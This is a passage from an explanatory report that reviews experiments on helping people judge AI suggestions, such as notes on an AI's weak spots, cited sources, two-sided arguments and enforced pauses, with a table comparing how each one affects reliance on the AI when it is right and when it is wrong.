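On the reviews and the birds, people with the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate than people working alone. On the satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. But people with the AI and the notes were not significantly more accurate overall than people with only the AI in any of the three tasks. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for adding notes to an existing AI, though with about 25 people in each group it could have missed a useful effect.

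The notes clearly helped with one of the six weak categories. The AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker that people could tell apart by eye, and people who used the AI without a note tended to accept its mistakes. People who saw a note did about as well as people who had no AI.

The notes didn't help people with the reviews that the AI tended to get wrong. Every review was either genuine or fake, so when a note gave the AI's accuracy as 20%, people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. They seem not to have done this. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to do once they learned that the AI was probably wrong. As with general warnings, doubting the AI was most useful to people who could recognise the right answer themselves.

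The notes may also have led people to rely more on the AI for items that had no note, a version of the implied truth effect. That extra reliance would have been sensible here, because the AI was nearly always right on those items. People rated the AI as no less helpful or trustworthy when it came with notes, so a company might lose little by disclosing its product's weaknesses.

A chatbot company would find such notes harder to write. It would need to know which questions its chatbot gets wrong and recognise them when users ask them, and an update could make the notes out of date. It could warn users about some weak spots, such as train times or legal citations, but could not list them all. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping the notes few and short so that users are less likely to start ignoring them.

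Training could teach people to recognise these weak spots without a note. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly less accurate when it was right. A good course should produce the same pattern, but the people who knew more may also have differed in many other ways. The four-minute text in the Estonian school experiment produced the opposite pattern. Practice may matter more than reading. In Cabrera and colleagues' review task, people who saw the notes improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each review, or about 18 points over the whole task. This result was exploratory, and nobody tested whether the improvement lasted once the notes were gone.

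### Comparing the options

The table compares an AI that has each option with the same AI without it. For pauses, the baseline is an AI that explained its suggestion immediately.

| Option | Source | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues | Agreement rose from 78% to 83% | Agreement rose from 67% to 78% | A paragraph to read |
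| Real sources | Kim and colleagues | Agreement fell from 78% to 68% | Agreement rose from 67% to 73% | About 10 to 30 seconds per question |
| Arguments for and against | Palod and colleagues | Acceptance fell from 54% to 47% | Acceptance rose from 60% to 68% | Two arguments to read |
| Checking button | McVerry | Trust fell among those who clicked | Not tested | A click and a result to read |
| Enforced pause | Buçinca and colleagues | Following fell from 64% to 48% | Accuracy probably fell slightly | A first attempt, a click or a 30-second wait |
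| Notes on weak spots | Cabrera and colleagues | Clear help in one of six weak categories | No clear change | A sentence on some answers |

Real sources and two-sided arguments are the only options here that improved both figures. The evidence for sources is much stronger, but it applies to links a researcher has already judged relevant.

These results don't prove that the alternatives generally work better than a disclaimer. The fixed disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment did at least as well on law-school questions as sources did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but it did less well on questions about jars of beans. The experiments used different questions, and hardly any compared a disclaimer with these alternatives on the same task.

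The alternatives also take more of users' time, so it may make sense to use them only where an error would be serious, such as when a chatbot gives a dose for a child, and not when it suggests a substitute for butter. *Who Does What?* mentions proposals for "selective frictions" of this kind. Suppose a 30-second pause lets people correct 19 in every 100 wrong answers, as in the meal experiment, and 5% of answers are wrong. Ignoring any harm to right answers, the pause is worthwhile only if avoiding an error saves more than about 53 minutes.
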